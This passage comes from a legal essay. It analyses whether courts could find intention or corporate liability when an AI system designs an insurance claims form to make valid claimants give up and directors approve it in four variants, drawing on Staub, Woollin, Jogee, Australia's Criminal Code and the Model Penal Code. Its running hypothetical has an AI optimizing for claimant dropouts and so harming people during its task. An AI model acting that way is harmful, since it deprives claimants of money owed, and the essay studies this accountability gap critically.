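Suppose that a human analyst at the insurer had designed the form to make claimants give up, described it in the file as a way to get cleaner records, and sent it to the director in C. If the law forbade that aim, the reasoning in *Staub* would apply naturally, because the analyst had the motive, intended the result and caused it through a director who never looked. If an AI system designed the same form, the rule would be hard to apply, because the system is not a supervisor to whom the employer has delegated authority as its agent, and the law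 recognizes no motive in it. The 2,000 claimants would have a weaker case in court because software had taken over the analyst's job.

A claimant could look for the motive among the people who set up the system. If an analyst had told the system to find ways to put off people with valid claims, the analyst would have the necessary intention, and the system would only be the analyst's tool. In the original case, however, the analysts only asked for savings. They may have been careless, but *Staub* requires intention.

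Justice Alito, who agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, thought the motive must be in the mind of whoever makes the decision. He would have treated an officer who merely rubber-stamps a recommendation as having delegated the decision to whoever recommended it. This works well when a person like Korenchuk made the recommendation. In C, it would mean the director had delegated the decision to software, which has no mind in which a court could find a motive.

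Plaintiffs who challenge AI hiring tools can avoid this problem by alleging disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the motive. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that an applicant could pursue such claims against a software company as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. If an insurer built its own claims system, there would be no outside company to treat as its agent, and claimants with valid claims aren't a protected group.

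### Authorizing an offence

Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closer to treating an approval as the company's intention. Under section 12.3, if an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a court must attribute that state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Fault elements other than negligence* sets out the section with a commentary.

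A prosecutor can prove this through the board or through a high managerial agent, meaning someone whose duties are responsible enough that their conduct may fairly be assumed to represent the company's policy. If the prosecutor relies on such a manager, the company has a defence if it proves that it took due care to prevent the offence. A prosecutor can also show that the company had a culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in question, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" here includes practices as well as policies and rules, so the prosecutor can also use evidence of what employees reasonably thought their managers would accept.

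If it were an offence to intentionally deprive policyholders of money they are entitled to, the director in B would commit it. The director is probably senior enough to count as a high managerial agent, so the court would attribute the intention to the insurer. The outcome may be the same in A, because under section 5.2 of the Code a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The director in A has read a forecast of this result.

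Commentators disagree about C. Nobody at the insurer has the intention, but a habit of signing proposals unread might count as a culture that tolerates the offence. The legal scholar Eric Colvin argued that the fault can be in a company's culture even if no individual has it, but the Attorney-General's Department holds that some human agent must have acted with intention, knowledge or recklessness.

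The commentary defends this view with the example of a construction company that neglects safety, where a crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a worker. The company may be guilty of manslaughter through its negligence. But if its culture alone could supply an intention to kill, nothing would distinguish corporate manslaughter from corporate murder. According to the commentary, the only way to separate them is to examine the crane driver's state of mind.

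That argument is strong when there is a crane driver. In C, the nearest equivalent to the driver is an AI system that optimized for dropouts, and the official reading requires a human. An insurer could therefore fall outside this section if the system did all the planning and no employee knew the plan. Colvin's reading would cover that case, but a prosecutor would still need a way to distinguish a company that intends a harm from one that is just badly run. The prosecutor could look at how the company responded each time it learned of the dropouts, which is also how we would tell Brown's two green companies apart.

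Section 2.07 of the *Model Penal Code* concentrates on people at the top, and Delaware has adopted nearly the same wording. Under the Delaware Code's *Criminal liability of organizations* (2016), an organization is guilty if its board or a high managerial agent, acting on its behalf, engaged in, authorized, requested, commanded or "recklessly tolerated" the conduct that makes up the offence. The organization's culture is not a separate ground for liability. But a manager can recklessly tolerate something without permitting it, whereas according to the Australian commentary, it is doubtful that simply failing to prevent an offence counts as permitting it. A director who leaves the file closed because they suspect what it contains might therefore be worse off in Delaware than in Australia. The US federal courts usually require no approval, since they hold a corporation responsible for crimes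 its employees commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit.

### When knowing counts as intending

Most of these rules depend at some point on whether the signatory intended the result, so it matters whether foreseeing it counts as intending it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the director in B causes the loss purposely and the director in A only knowingly. To act knowingly, a person must also be aware of the relevant circumstances. If the forecast had listed only "reduced claim volume", a director who never realized that the claims were valid would not have knowingly deprived anyone of money the company owed.

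Tort law usually holds that a person intends both the consequences they desire and those they believe are substantially certain to result. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes this traditional definition in a footnote in *Staub*.

English criminal law takes a similar position on murder. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if he had realized there was a "substantial risk" of it. The House of Lords held that this was too broad because it blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn approved an earlier test, summarizing its effect as "a result foreseen as virtually certain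 is an intended result".

The virtual certainty test resembles Sidgwick's view but is narrower, since Sidgwick also counted results the agent foresaw as merely probable. Lord Steyn added that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law. The model direction also sets out when jurors may *find* intention, so there is some room to argue that virtual certainty permits the finding without requiring it.

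When there are many victims, the test's result for the director in A depends on how the charge describes them. Suppose 20,000 people receive the form and the forecast is that 2,000 will give up. It is virtually certain that many people will lose money, but each recipient has only a 10% chance of being one of them. The director therefore foresaw the loss as virtually certain if the charge is about claimants in general, but foresaw only a risk, which is closer to recklessness, if it is about one named claimant. Describing the victims as claimants in general seems better, because it would be strange if an executive could avoid intending a harm by spreading it over enough people.

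The test also concerns what the accused actually foresaw. A director who sincerely disbelieves the system's forecast doesn't foresee the result as virtually certain, even if the system puts the probability at 99%. That defence would be more believable from a director who had rejected some of the system's earlier forecasts than from one who had always based budgets on them.

In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ruled that foreseeing a companion's crime is evidence, and "sometimes powerful evidence", of intending to help with it, but is not the same as intending to help. Jogee had stood at the door of a house, holding a bottle and shouting encouragement, while his companion Hirsi stabbed a man inside. Since the 1980s, courts had convicted people like Jogee of murder if they carried on with one crime while foreseeing that a companion might commit a worse one. The Court decided that this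 had been a mistake. It also agreed with the legal scholar J. C. Smith that foreseeing something and authorizing it "are not the same at all".

*Woollin* and *Jogee* are consistent because *Woollin* was about what the accused was sure his own act would do, while *Jogee* was about what the accused thought another person might do. Signing an approval can raise either issue. The form itself will make people give up, so on that point the director in A is closer to *Woollin*. But if the director only suspects that the operations manager will leave the helpline unstaffed to increase the dropouts, signing is evidence that the director meant to help the manager do it, and a jury would weigh it along with everything else the director did.

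Intentions can also be conditional. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of bank robbers who take guns and hope not to need them, but intend to shoot if they meet resistance. Similarly, a director might approve a plan that lets the system lengthen the form whenever too few people give up. A director who understands and accepts that part of the plan intends the longer form if the first version saves too little, and hoping not to need it is no defence.

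### The four directors in court

The table applies each rule to the four variants, assuming the losses would be unlawful if someone had the required state of mind. In variant D, the director has read the forecast.

| Rule | A: signs for the files | B: signs for the savings | C: signs unread | D: signs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Makes the January form the insurer's |
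| Approval of decision and basis | Decision, perhaps not basis | Both | Decision only | Depends on the reason for signing |
| California punitive damages | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Possible or likely, as in A and B |
| Adviser's motive | No motive in the system | No motive in the system | No motive in the system | No motive in the system |
| Australian corporate fault | Intention, through awareness | Intention | None, on the official reading | Intention, for later losses |
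| *Model Penal Code* | Knowledge | Purpose | Recklessness or negligence | At least knowledge, for later losses |
| Virtual certainty | Probably intention | Intention | No intention | Probably intention, for later losses |

B is legally simple, and the only difficulty is proof. An email about the savings or a record of the director turning down a helpline would help.

The director in A does much worse in court than under most of the philosophical accounts. Saying "I only wanted cleaner files" might help under the rule from *Praprotnik*, and it could reduce the director's mental state from purpose to knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*. It would make little difference in tort or under the Australian code, where awareness of a sufficiently certain result is enough. A lawyer advising this director would probably focus less on the director's aims than on whether the forecast was reliable and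 whether the director believed it.

Replacing a human planner with an AI system changes the most in C. If a person had designed the form to make claimants give up, a court could look for the intention in that person. When an AI system designs it, the director doesn't have that intention, and the law can't recognize one in the system. A claimant might use the rules on meaningful human review to show that the director never properly decided, but that wouldn't establish the intention. The claimant would have to argue negligence, or show that the director left the file closed to avoid knowing what was in it.

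In D, the court would have to treat the periods before and after April separately. Ratification can make the insurer responsible for the form from January, but if the charge requires a guilty mind and only the director had one, the charge covers only the claimants who gave up from April on. To include the first 500, a prosecutor would have to find someone who knew about the dropouts in January and let the form go out, or show that the company later decided to keep those claimants' money.
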